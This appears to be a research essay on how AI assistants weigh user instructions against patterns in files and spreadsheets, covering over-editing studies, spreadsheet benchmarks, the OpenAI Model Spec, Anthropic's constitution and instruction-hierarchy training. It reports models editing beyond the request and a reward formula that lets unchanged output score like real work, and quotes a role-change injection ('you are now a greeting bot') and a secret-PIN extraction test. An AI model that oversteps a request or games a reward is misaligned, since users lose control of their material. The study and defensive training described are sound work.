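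A simpler account makes the same two predictions. Models may prefer an explicit statement about what to do over a pattern they have to infer, wherever the statement comes from. "Use print()" is explicit, while a module full of logging calls only shows what someone did before. An agent with this preference would notice the conflict and still follow the file. It would also obey the added sentence, which explicitly addresses this kind of conflict. Xu and Wu always delivered the rule through a high-ranked channel and the code through a low-ranked one, so we can't tell from their results which account is right.

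The argument from training also has a gap. A hierarchy determines which instruction a model follows, but a logging call isn't an instruction. Xu and Wu cite a benchmark, Harness-IF, in which agents followed rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions, but that is a conflict between two rules. Training would explain their own result only if it also made models discount tool output as evidence, not just refuse commands in it.

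Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment suggests that models don't always discount tool output that conflicts with written instructions. One outdated line in the instruction file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. Agents ran the command or otherwise used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, but in 76 of those 78 they then ran tests elsewhere. Tool output about the missing folder was enough to make them abandon the instruction, though they didn't correct the file in any of the study's 732 runs. However, a missing folder shows that an instruction can't work, while print still works in a project that uses logging. This evidence therefore only rules out a very rigid ranking of written instructions over tool output.

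Zhu and colleagues' results partly support the simpler account. Their written rule worked far more reliably than their code example, although both were in the task description. The form of the guidance therefore matters even when its rank stays the same, though only the rule had a priority clause. Their comparison of the task description with the instruction file can't show which account is right, because both channels rank high.

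The evidence closest to a direct test comes from Mohammadi and colleagues. Their STYLE.md was an ordinary file in the workspace, so the agents presumably read it with a tool, as they did the code. If so, they followed the written rule even though it had no more authority than the code. But the tasks in at least the follow-up experiment included an instruction to reread STYLE.md, which may have given it the authority of the task.

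### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary the route of the rule and the route of the code independently. To lower the rank of the rule, researchers could remove it from the instruction file and put it in a comment at the top of a module that the agent has to open. To raise the rank of the code, they could paste the existing modules into the user's message. The two explanations then make different predictions:

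| Rule arrives in | Code arrives in | If rank decides | If explicitness decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Tool output | Agent follows the rule | Agent follows the rule |
| Tool output | Tool output | Rule loses its advantage | Agent follows the rule |
| Instruction file | User message | Rule loses its advantage | Agent follows the rule |
| Tool output | User message | Agent follows the code | Agent follows the rule |

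Xu and Wu tested only the case in the first row, where the predictions agree. The predictions differ most clearly in the last row. If both influences are real, agents would follow the rule less often as its rank fell but would not switch to the code entirely. The second row resembles a spreadsheet where a note above the dates gives one format and 200 rows use another, since the note and the rows reach the model together.

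Several details could spoil the comparison. The user's request must not tell the agent to consult the comment, because that would give the comment the user's authority. The rule's wording must stay the same in every row, and a second version could replace "use print" with "we use print" to test whether the command form matters. Researchers would also need runs with no rule to measure how often agents copy the code unprompted. A comment inside a module is closer to the code than an instruction file is, so some runs should put the rule in a separate document that a tool returns. A model may also treat pasted code as quoted material, even inside a user's message.

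Even a clear effect of rank would not show that hierarchy training caused it, because models might learn from ordinary conversations that user messages matter more than search results. To test the effect of hierarchy training, researchers would have to run the same projects on two versions of one model that differ only in whether they received that training.

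## How much of the material to change

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and apply an instruction to parts of the material that the user wanted left alone. Researchers call this over-editing. For example, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an instruction file when the user had asked only for a new feature.

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of forty formulas, one for each order, meant to add the price, tax and shipping. The user writes, "The total in row 17 leaves out shipping. Please fix the formula." The assistant could correct that one cell or all forty. It could also round the totals, add error checks and restyle the sheet.

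The other 39 formulas help show what the user wants. If they already include shipping, only row 17 needs to change. If they all leave it out, the user has probably noticed one instance of a repeated mistake. Correcting only row 17 would then make it different from the rest, which is a reason to change the others too, though row 17 might be the only order that the company shipped. Nothing in the request or the sheet supports the restyling.

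### Measuring unnecessary changes

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know the smallest edit that would have worked. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started with 400 short, working Python functions and put one or two small errors into each, such as "<" where the code needed "<=". They kept a function only if it then failed its tests. The smallest repair is to undo the errors, which takes a single-token change in half the tasks and never affects more than two lines.

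They then counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the broken function into the model's version, ignoring comments and layout. They divided this number by the length of the longer version and subtracted the same ratio for the smallest repair. For example, if both versions have 100 tokens and the model changed 21 where one would have been enough, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. They included only repairs that passed the tests. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, rises when a repair introduces more branches and nesting.

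The excess figure agrees well with programmers' judgments of repairs. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases. But a large excess does not always mean over-editing. Of 100 high-excess repairs checked, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

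In one task, a function needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix, so a benchmark that only ran the tests would score the two equally.

Most repairs were less extreme. Zhu, Lim and Kan examined 8,195 working repairs by five leading models. Of these, 2,644 (32%) had no excess, about half had an excess above 0.1, and 530 (6%) had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 produced 213 of those 530, so the rate of over-editing depends heavily on the model.

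### Which bugs provoke it

Models over-edited most when the bug involved picking items out of a list or testing a condition. Slice errors, where the code takes a stretch of a list that starts or ends one place off, led to the largest average excess, 0.353. Errors in list positions averaged 0.244 and reversed sort orders 0.239. Reversed conditions averaged 0.207 but led to the most added complexity.

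Difficulty doesn't explain this ranking, because slice errors also had the highest pass rate of the six listed types, at 87.4%. Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that these bugs are ambiguous. An off-by-one index could be a slip or a sign that the function never checks its input, and a model that treats it as the second will add checks. The evidence for ranking slice errors first is weak, however, because only 3 of the 400 main tasks contain one, and the larger set of variants used in this analysis came from the same 400 problems.

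Among the 530 most heavily edited repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the whole task again instead of correcting the existing solution. More than a third changed what the function returned or did. For instance, one function wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the function's bugs but also made it write a single list, which passed the tests but could break any program that reads the file line by line.

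These models seem to treat a request to fix a bug as a request for robust code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, by contrast, agents adding a new function nearly always copied the form of the closest existing ones. The difference may arise because a bug report, unlike a request for another function like the others, gives the model a reason to distrust the existing code.

The wording of the test may also have encouraged additions. The user's message gave the full specification and ended, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." "Complete" suggests that something is missing, and a model with the specification could easily write the function from scratch.

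### Asking for a smaller edit

In a second version of the test, the request continued with "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Zhu, Lim and Kan compared the two versions in 50 settings, each a model with a particular reasoning mode. The average excess fell in all 50, and the share of functions repaired at the first attempt rose in 40. Across all settings, excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The table gives results for some of the reasoning models:

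| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with clause | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
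| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The clause most improved the models that over-edited most, but GPT-5.5 with the clause still made more than twice as many unnecessary code changes as Claude Opus 4.7 without it. Neither newer versions nor reasoning reliably solved the problem. Over-editing fell with each of the three GPT-5 releases but rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

The design of the tasks probably contributed to the higher pass rates. Each function was correct apart from one or two small errors, so any change beyond fixing them could break working code. In a function with deeper faults, keeping as much of the code as possible might preserve some of those faults.

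More specific wording can reduce the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the clause. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and limiting the patch to three changed lines reduced it to 0.024, with little effect on pass rates. A three-line limit suits repairs that never need more than two lines, but it would be too strict for a spreadsheet where all forty formulas are wrong.

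Asking for minimal edits did not work reliably with a smaller model. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, such as variable names and the style of error handling. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three models and larger on code written by two others. The tasks were also harder, since each required a real change from an open-source Rust project, and Olmo3 7B passed all the tests on only 12% to 24% of the tasks. The smaller model, the long list or the harder tasks could explain the difference.

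### Editing toward the model's own style

The same study shows that who wrote the code affects how much of it a model changes. Five models each wrote their own versions of existing functions, then each made the same requested changes to all the versions. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not change its own code less than other models' code.

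In one example, Olmo3 7B made the requested change to a function written by Qwen3.5 but also renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td", which nobody had asked for. If some of these extra changes come from a model's preference for its own style, over-editing is partly a case of the model's default style replacing a pattern in the material. A spreadsheet assistant might likewise correct a formula and also convert the dates beside it to the format it would have used.

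Developers can train models to make smaller edits. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. Repairs scored well if they worked and had little excess editing. On programs with a single bug of a kind not seen in training, excess editing fell from 0.089 to 0.024, and the pass rate rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.3%. Every task could be solved with a tiny repair, so the results don't show whether the model would still make a large change when the user needed one.

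Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on requested changes of varying size. This roughly halved how much it edited and improved its results on code written by four other models. However, the trained model returned the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks. It also often failed to use a new name throughout a function after the name had changed elsewhere in the project.

Their scoring formula may explain this. It multiplies a similarity score by a working-code score. The similarity score is 1 / (1 + 0.33*r*), where *r* is the size of the model's edit divided by the size of the human developer's. The working-code score adds 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests the code passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour.

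| Model's answer | Similarity | Working code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit, same size as the developer's | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Correct edit, twice that size | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| No change, if the code still builds | about 1 | 0.6 | about 0.60 |

A model that returned the code unchanged could therefore score as well as one that completed the task with an edit twice as large as the developer's. An assistant trained this way might correct row 17 and leave the same mistake in the other 39 rows, even if the user had asked it to correct every row.

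### What spreadsheet benchmarks reward

Spreadsheet benchmarks differ in whether they penalize changes outside the request. *SpreadsheetBench 2* is strict about them. Its 321 tasks consist of 97 templates to complete, 100 financial models to extend, 100 workbooks with errors to find and fix, and 24 charts or similar summaries to create. The prompt instructs agents to "strictly avoid altering any cells that already contain values unless explicitly instructed" and to preserve the original formatting as far as possible. Except in the chart tasks, an agent succeeds only if every cell matches a reference workbook, including those that needed no change, so one unnecessary correction to a formula could fail the whole task.

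The highest overall score in the paper is 34.89%, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed by GPT-5.2 at 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.68%. Newer models have since replaced all three. On the financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly changed 89.69% of the cells that needed changing but completed only 34% of the tasks. For workbooks with errors, the figures were 50.38% and 12%. One wrong value among hundreds of required changes also fails a task, so these gaps don't measure over-editing. Measuring it would require a separate count of the cells that the agent changed unnecessarily.

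In some of its failures, Claude changed too much or too little of the material. In one task, it had to correct font colours in a company valuation, where blue marked typed-in numbers and black marked calculations. It made 13 changes, most of them to formulas that nobody had asked it to correct, and skipped the colours. In one cell, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3 when only the font needed to become blue. In another task, it was too cautious and fixed only two of the three cases of double counting it found.

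Claude also made mistakes by copying neighbouring formulas. In calculating a company's debt-to-equity ratio, it used the definition of debt from the ratio in the next row, a definition that included short-term loans. The reference answer used only long-term loans, and for one year Claude's result was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. In a banking model it made the opposite mistake, writing textbook formulas without checking the workbook's layout, and got 3 of 73 cells right.

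*Spreadsheet-RL* grades answers much more leniently. It trains models by reinforcement learning on tasks from an Excel forum, and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the original SpreadsheetBench from 12.0% to 23.4%. Better tools and instructions produced most of this gain, and the training itself added about four points. An answer earns the full reward if the calculated values in a specified region match the reference, and nothing otherwise. The prompt tells the model to make the smallest necessary changes, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the region were row 17 alone, an agent could correct that cell, overwrite the other 39 formulas, restyle the sheet and still earn the full reward.

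The tools also make a wide edit as easy as a narrow one. The agent can fill a formula down a whole range with a single call, and the tool adjusts the cell references in each row. This prevents mistakes when all forty formulas need the same correction, but one wrong guess about the range also changes forty cells.

Neither paper describes tasks in which the workbook's pattern and the user's request conflict. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also tries to exclude requests whose scope is unclear. The experts who wrote its tasks required each one to have a single solution that follows from the workbook and the instruction, and reviewers sent ambiguous tasks back for revision. The request about row 17 would fail this requirement if all forty formulas left out shipping. A high score on either benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of how an assistant handles that request.

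### What users want to see before a change spreads

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, studied how people check an agent's work in Excel. They first gave eight people an agent that worked in steps, explained each step and highlighted every cell it changed. Four of them found that the highlights hid the logic behind the new values. Clicking through a large range to read each formula was impractical, and participants suggested showing the formulas and the cells they depend on from the start.

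Five of the eight also hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict what a correction would do to later steps. One wanted to know what "exactly is going to change". They had no way to undo a step or compare two versions, so even small corrections felt risky.

The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that begins with a plan the user can edit and pauses after each significant change to show the formula, its input cells and its output cells. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees that formula and its range instead of 500 highlights. In the shipping correction, the user would see from the forty-row range that the agent had changed more than row 17. The user can then correct that step alone, and PISTA keeps the original version for comparison.

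Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version without these features. They completed about the same share of the work with each (53% and 50%), but found slightly more problems when using PISTA (2.12 per session against 1.75). They also rated PISTA better for understanding and guiding the agent. Only six people used the display of formulas and ranges, while fifteen used the branching feature for trying alternatives. The participants were young and mostly graduate students, and the tasks were short, so the study is better evidence of what such users want than of how many unwanted edits they would catch at work.

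### Prose documents

The evidence on over-editing comes mainly from studies of code, with some from spreadsheets. None of these studies tests whether an assistant asked to change a document's house style, tone or numbering also rewrites text the user wanted to keep.

A correct edit to prose can also require changes throughout a document. If a user wants a report's parts numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of I, II, III, the assistant has to change every heading and every reference such as "see Part IV", but it should leave "Henry IV" and the surrounding sentences unchanged. Counting changed words would reveal a rewritten paragraph but would be a poor measure of harm. Changing "may" to "must" in a contract alters one word and can create an obligation, and a document has no test suite to detect the error.

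## What the assistant should do

The guidance that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models is mostly about instructions, but it also covers how a model should treat everything else it reads, and that part provides much of the answer for the column of dates.

### OpenAI's ranking

OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, by the count of a Japanese news site in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The core of the document is a ranking called the chain of command. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defines six levels:

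| Level | What it contains | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | Root |
| Developer | Instructions from the application's developer | Root and system |
| User | The user's instructions, and some defaults | Higher levels; for the defaults, also an explicit instruction |
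| Guideline | Weaker defaults | Explicit instructions, or hints in the context |
| No authority | The model's earlier replies, tool output, attached files, quoted text | Does not apply |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the newest Model Spec with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

A user can override a user-level default only by saying so, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Hints can also come from background knowledge or the user's history. Suppose a model is adding rows to a table and would normally write dates month first, as in 04/03/2026. That habit is at most a guideline, so 200 existing day-first dates are enough to override it. But if the user has asked for year-month-day, the model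 should follow that request instead of the pattern.

Some defaults should hold no matter how long the pattern against them is. The newest version tells models to approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective, and Newsroom America reports that a model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. A user who has supported one side of a dispute in forty messages still hasn't asked the model to support it too.

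A model should treat everything on the bottom level as information. It should notice an instruction inside a file but doesn't have to obey it. The same is true if the file is pasted into the chat, because OpenAI asks models to work out where pasted text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted text. The model's own replies have no authority either, so fifty scripted answers of "EU" don't justify ignoring an instruction to answer "USA".

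A user can give authority to material, sometimes implicitly. When someone asks a coding assistant for a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. An AGENTS.md file in the current folder deserves more trust than a stuff.txt file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. A note above the column that reads "dates as DD/MM/YYYY" could gain authority in this way, but the dates themselves could not because they contain no instruction.

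Even a genuine instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects that it is a mistake. For example, a line in AGENTS.md about print() might be a mistake if the project has long since moved to logging. Under the same version, models should also consider the intent behind an instruction, within limits. A model may suggest how to settle a user's quarrel with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

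The 2026 version describes two dangers in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. A model may point out something the user has overlooked, but its prediction of what the user would eventually decide does not count as the user's decision.

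日本時事新聞 reports that models must now also distinguish what a user said from what the models inferred. They now need explicit, specific permission to cause side effects that burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made a similar complaint about an earlier version. One example comes close to a pattern conflict. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it straight away and refusing as violations, and says the model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little.

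The older wish in that example is itself an instruction about this kind of situation. A column of dates includes no instruction to double-check later requests, so it gives an assistant much less reason to stop.

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite for measuring the gap.

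### Anthropic's reading of a request

Anthropic relies less on ranks and more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues distinguish several things a principal may want from one request. Immediate desires are the outcome the person is asking for now. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want a few to choose from. Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A user who reports one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Background standards are the expectations a user would not think to mention.

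For the ten new rows, the user's immediate desire is for dates in year-month-day form. The final goal may be a file that another program can import, or a correct total for April. The background standards include the existing date format, font, column order and number of decimals. The request changes only the date format, so the assistant should keep the other standards in the new rows.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect decisions that are the user's to make. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concern but should then fix it the user's way.

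The two companies largely agree on instructions inside shared material. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but it should take their presence into account when it decides how to do what the user wants. If the sender asks for a reply by Friday, Claude isn't obliged to send one, but a good summary of the email would mention the deadline. A pattern in the material can likewise change the best response without being a command. Neither the ranking nor the list of things people want settles how much a pattern should matter when a request conflicts with it.

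### Why a pattern can't overrule a request

On the simplest view, a pattern has no authority, so the assistant should follow any instruction that conflicts with it. The main reason to hold this view is that it keeps users in control. Users know what they typed, but they may not know what is in row 140 of a table, let alone in the files an agent opened on its own. If enough examples could override an instruction, users would have to read all the material to be sure that a plain request would work. Anyone able to edit that material could also steer the assistant by repeating an example often enough, without adding a suspicious command.

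This view is right about who decides, but it settles fewer cases than it seems to because most requests don't mention a format. In those cases, an assistant that ignored the patterns in its material would use its own default format.

Explicit instructions need interpreting too. When a user asks the assistant to fix the total in row 17, the other 39 formulas help show whether to correct one cell or all forty. Those formulas aren't instructions, but the assistant would understand the user's request less well if it ignored them.

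### How good the evidence is

A stronger view is that the pattern is evidence of what the user wants, and often better evidence than the request. Two hundred rows of dates in one format may reflect years of use and a deliberate choice, whereas the request may have taken five seconds to type. People forget which file is open, ask for a format out of habit, or don't remember what else uses the column. A careful human assistant told to write the dates differently might reasonably suspect a mistake.

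Suppose that 95% of the people who add rows to this sheet want to keep its day-first dates, but 1% of this group asks for year-month-day by mistake. Of the 5% who want year-month-day, 90% ask for it. Out of 10,000 users, 95 then ask for the new format by mistake and 450 ask because they want it. So about 83% of the users who ask for year-month-day want it, even though the existing pattern matches what 95% of all users want.

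The request is good evidence of what the user wants because people seldom ask for a format they don't want. With the same error rates, the pattern would be the better guess only if fewer than about 1.1% of users wanted the new format. A user who writes "unlike the rows above, use year-month-day" has clearly seen the column. If mistakes fell to one in a thousand for requests worded like that, such a request would be genuine about 98% of the time.

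The other 17% are a good reason for the assistant to tell the user that the formats now differ. But if it overrode the request for their sake, the 83% would have to argue with it to get what they had already asked for.

The pattern should count for more when the request shows signs of a mistake. Suppose the user writes, "Use year-month-day, like the rest of the column," but the column is day-first. The two parts of the request conflict. The stated aim is to match the existing rows, and the user has probably misremembered their format, so the assistant should write 03/04/2026 and explain why. It would still be following the user's request to match the column.

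### People outside the conversation

Someone other than the user may maintain the sheet, sort the column next month, or compare it with last year's for an audit. In a code project, a programmer who opens one module will expect errors to work as they do in the next. Consistency lets these people understand the whole after reading a part, and a single exception can mean that they have to check everything. This is true whatever the user intends, and whether or not the original choice was a good one. Even though day-first dates have no special merit, a column is easier to use when all its dates are in the same format.

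The newest Model Spec gives this argument some support. One of its five values is to act with care, and 日本時事新聞 reports that this covers both the user who asked for the result and the people who use or depend on it. Models should also follow the setting's social and professional norms, which in many offices and most software teams would include matching the existing work.

Still, those people are usually not the assistant's principals. The user may have already weighed their interests, or may be the person who maintains the sheet. Consistency preserves bad patterns as well as good ones. A project that is phasing out a library, like the one that was removing MUI, will be inconsistent for a while unless its developers replace every import at once. If assistants put uniformity ahead of instructions, nobody could use one to start a gradual migration.

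Maintainers who want a convention to be binding can write it in an instruction file or add a check that rejects other formats. The assistant then has a rule to weigh against the request, and a ranking of sources can help it decide which to follow. Without such a rule, the maintainers' interest is a reason to warn the user and perhaps offer to convert the older rows, but not to refuse a harmless change.

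### A procedure

The assistant should follow a clear instruction wherever it applies and leave everything else unchanged. If the instructions don't address something, the assistant should follow the existing pattern. It should report any inconsistency it creates or finds, and ask before acting if a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

If a user asks the assistant to "add the April rows" to a sheet with day-first dates, it should use day-first dates too and doesn't need to mention the format. If the sheet changed format halfway down, the most recent rows are probably the better guide, and a short note about the choice would help.

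If the user asks for year-month-day dates in the new rows, the assistant should write them that way. It can report the mismatch in one sentence, such as "The new rows use year-month-day dates, while rows 2 to 201 are still day-first." A user who wanted both formats can ignore the sentence, and one who hadn't thought about it can ask the assistant to convert the other rows.

"Use year-month-day dates" is harder because it is unclear which rows it covers. If it comes with a request to add rows, the assistant should apply it only to those rows. Extending the format later takes one more message, but converting the old rows could do damage that is hard to reverse. If the dates are text and some rows came from an American system, 03/04/2026 might mean 4 March, and a conversion could record it as 3 April.

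The instruction should also cover rows the user asks for later in the same conversation. OpenAI tells models to assume that earlier context still applies when this is plausible, and the 2026 version of its guidance asks them to carry preferences forward so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The instruction shouldn't extend to a different workbook. The assistant should read an instruction narrowly only when its scope is unclear. A user who writes "change every date in this sheet to year-month-day" has specified the scope, so an assistant that stopped after ten rows would have failed to follow the instruction.

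When a pattern is a mistake, the user's silence about it is a weaker reason to continue it. Suppose a spreadsheet has 200 rows, each with a formula for the year's sales that adds up only January to November, and the user asks for ten more rows. The assistant follows patterns because they usually show what people want, and hardly anyone wants a yearly total without December. If the column's heading is "Full-year sales", the new rows should add up all twelve months. The assistant should leave the old formulas alone but tell the user about them prominently, because the old and new totals aren't comparable. If the heading is "January to November", the old formulas are correct and the new rows should use the same one.

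Without a heading, the assistant may not be able to tell from the sheet whether the omission was deliberate. Matching the old formulas keeps the rows comparable, while correcting the new ones avoids repeating a likely error. Either way, the sheet may contain wrong figures until the user decides, so warning the user matters more than which option the assistant picks. The assistant has a stronger reason to make the correction in new code, because a missing length check creates another security hole, even if the project already has many. Adding the check also rarely makes the new code incompatible with the old.

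### Reporting and asking

*ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of requests whose requirements contradict each other, suggests that models are often better at noticing a conflict than at reporting it. It scores detection with F1, which falls both when a model misses conflicts and when it flags ones that don't exist. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 91.5%. Yet models rarely told users about the conflict or asked which requirement to follow. Prompting them to seek clarification led them to ask needless questions.

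The detection score measures how well models find conflicts when they are looking for them, so they may notice fewer during ordinary work. Conflicts between an instruction and a pattern may be easier to miss because only the instruction is stated as a requirement. A model can also report a conflict and still choose badly. Claude Code reported nearly every conflict with a stale instruction file but still mostly followed the file.

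For most pattern conflicts, the assistant should act and then report what it did, without asking first. Needless questions take time, and OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can also get them into the habit of approving everything. A report doesn't have this effect, because the work is already done and the user can read on without replying.

Asking makes sense when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the interruption. The expected cost is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the time it would take to put things right. With invented figures, in minutes:

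| Choice to make | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Cost of asking | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format of ten new rows | 17% | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | Act and report |
| Whether to overwrite 200 text dates | 40% | 60 | 24 | 1 | Ask |
| Changing a figure that others will use tonight | 10% | 600 | 60 | 1 | Ask |

The two minutes in the first row apply only if the assistant reports what it did. If the user finds out three weeks later, when an import fails, the same wrong guess takes far longer to fix. Reporting is useful partly because it makes mistakes easy enough to fix that the assistant doesn't have to ask first. The assistant could also leave the 200 dates alone and offer to convert them.

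OpenAI gives similar advice about instructions in tool output. A model should ignore those unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer. The same reasoning about risk applies to patterns, even though they aren't instructions.

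Waiting for a reply takes more time when an agent works alone for hours. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. They think a pause is most likely to be worth the delay right before a destructive action.

### A formula on another sheet

The procedure is harder to apply when a clear request would break something the user did not mention. Suppose the dates are text, and a sheet called Summary adds up the sales for each month. Its formula takes the fourth and fifth characters of each date as the month. That gives "04", for April, when the date is 03/04/2026, but "6-", which matches no month, when the date is 2026-04-03. If the assistant adds ten April sales with year-month-day dates, the April total leaves out all ten, and the spreadsheet shows no error.

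The user presumably wants both the new date format and a correct total. An assistant that ignored the pattern would write the rows as requested but leave the total wrong. One that followed the pattern instead of the request would write day-first dates, which the user's other program might reject.

The assistant first has to discover the problem, since it knows nothing about Summary if it has read only twenty rows of the sales sheet. A request to break a long pattern is a good reason to look further, because other people may have built formulas that rely on the pattern. The assistant should search the workbook for formulas that read the column before it writes text dates in a new format. Real dates might be less of a concern, because spreadsheets usually store a date as a number with a display format, so cells that look different can still sort and calculate correctly.

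The case is much easier if each sales row has its own month formula beside the date and Summary reads the month from there. The assistant has to write that formula in the new rows anyway, so it can use a version that takes the sixth and seventh characters, which gives "04" again. The dates then have the requested format, the April total is right, and no existing cell has changed. The new formula breaks a second pattern, so the assistant should mention it in its report. Otherwise, someone could later copy the old formula down the column and bring the error back.

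If the month formula is on Summary itself, the assistant can't satisfy the whole request within the ten rows. It would have to edit Summary, which the user never mentioned and others may rely on. OpenAI requires models to stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and to seek approval if a wider scope would help. So the assistant should ask something like, "Summary can't read the month from year-month-day dates, so April would leave out these sales. Should I update its formula too, or keep the dates day-first?" The user can answer in a few seconds and probably didn't know that the formula had this limit.

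If nobody is available to answer during an overnight run, the assistant could save a copy of the workbook with the new rows and a corrected Summary formula, leave the original unchanged, and put the question at the top of its report. The user would lose little time whichever option they preferred.

The user might also reply, "Leave Summary alone, I'll fix it tomorrow." The assistant should then add the rows as requested. The April total will be wrong for a day, but the user knows this and has the right to decide. If the workbook sent Summary to a lender every evening, however, the lender would rely on a false figure without having agreed to it, and the user may have forgotten about the automatic message. The assistant should mention the message before adding the rows, because a user who had not thought of the lender has not given the specific permission this side effect requires.

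## Training models to rank their sources

Developers have to train a model to follow a ranking of sources. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own replies, and tool output last. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions of different rank either agreed or conflicted.

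"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training examples in which instructions of different rank agree. Each example splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and puts the parts in messages of different rank. The model is trained to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore every low-ranked instruction, and these examples help prevent this.

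When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in the user's text. The user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and tells it to output "Howdy, partner!" The correct reply lists the main verbs of that text, "are, output".

Training improved the model's resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training data did not include. But the model did worse than before on two tests of harmless requests that the researchers had designed to look like attacks. The training also treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict. A model that applied this rule to spreadsheets would ignore a note reading "dates as DD/MM/YYYY" above a column, even though the user would probably want it to follow the note.

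### Grading replies with a program

OpenAI's more recent method uses reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) first defines the correct behaviour in terms of sets. The set of acceptable replies, *B*, starts with every possible reply. For each instruction, from the highest rank to the lowest, *C* is the set of replies that satisfy it. If *B* and *C* overlap, the overlap becomes the new *B*. Otherwise, *B* stays the same and the model ignores that instruction. For example, if the system message asks for JSON, the user asks for French and a web page asks for plain text, the model should reply in French, in JSON.

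Each training task consists of a high-ranked instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that grades the reply. In one task, the system message gives the model a secret four-digit PIN and forbids the model to reveal it, so the program searches the reply for the PIN. The program checks only whether the reply obeys the high-ranked instruction, so it works with any text in the blank. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a model that fails one has probably followed the lower-ranked message.

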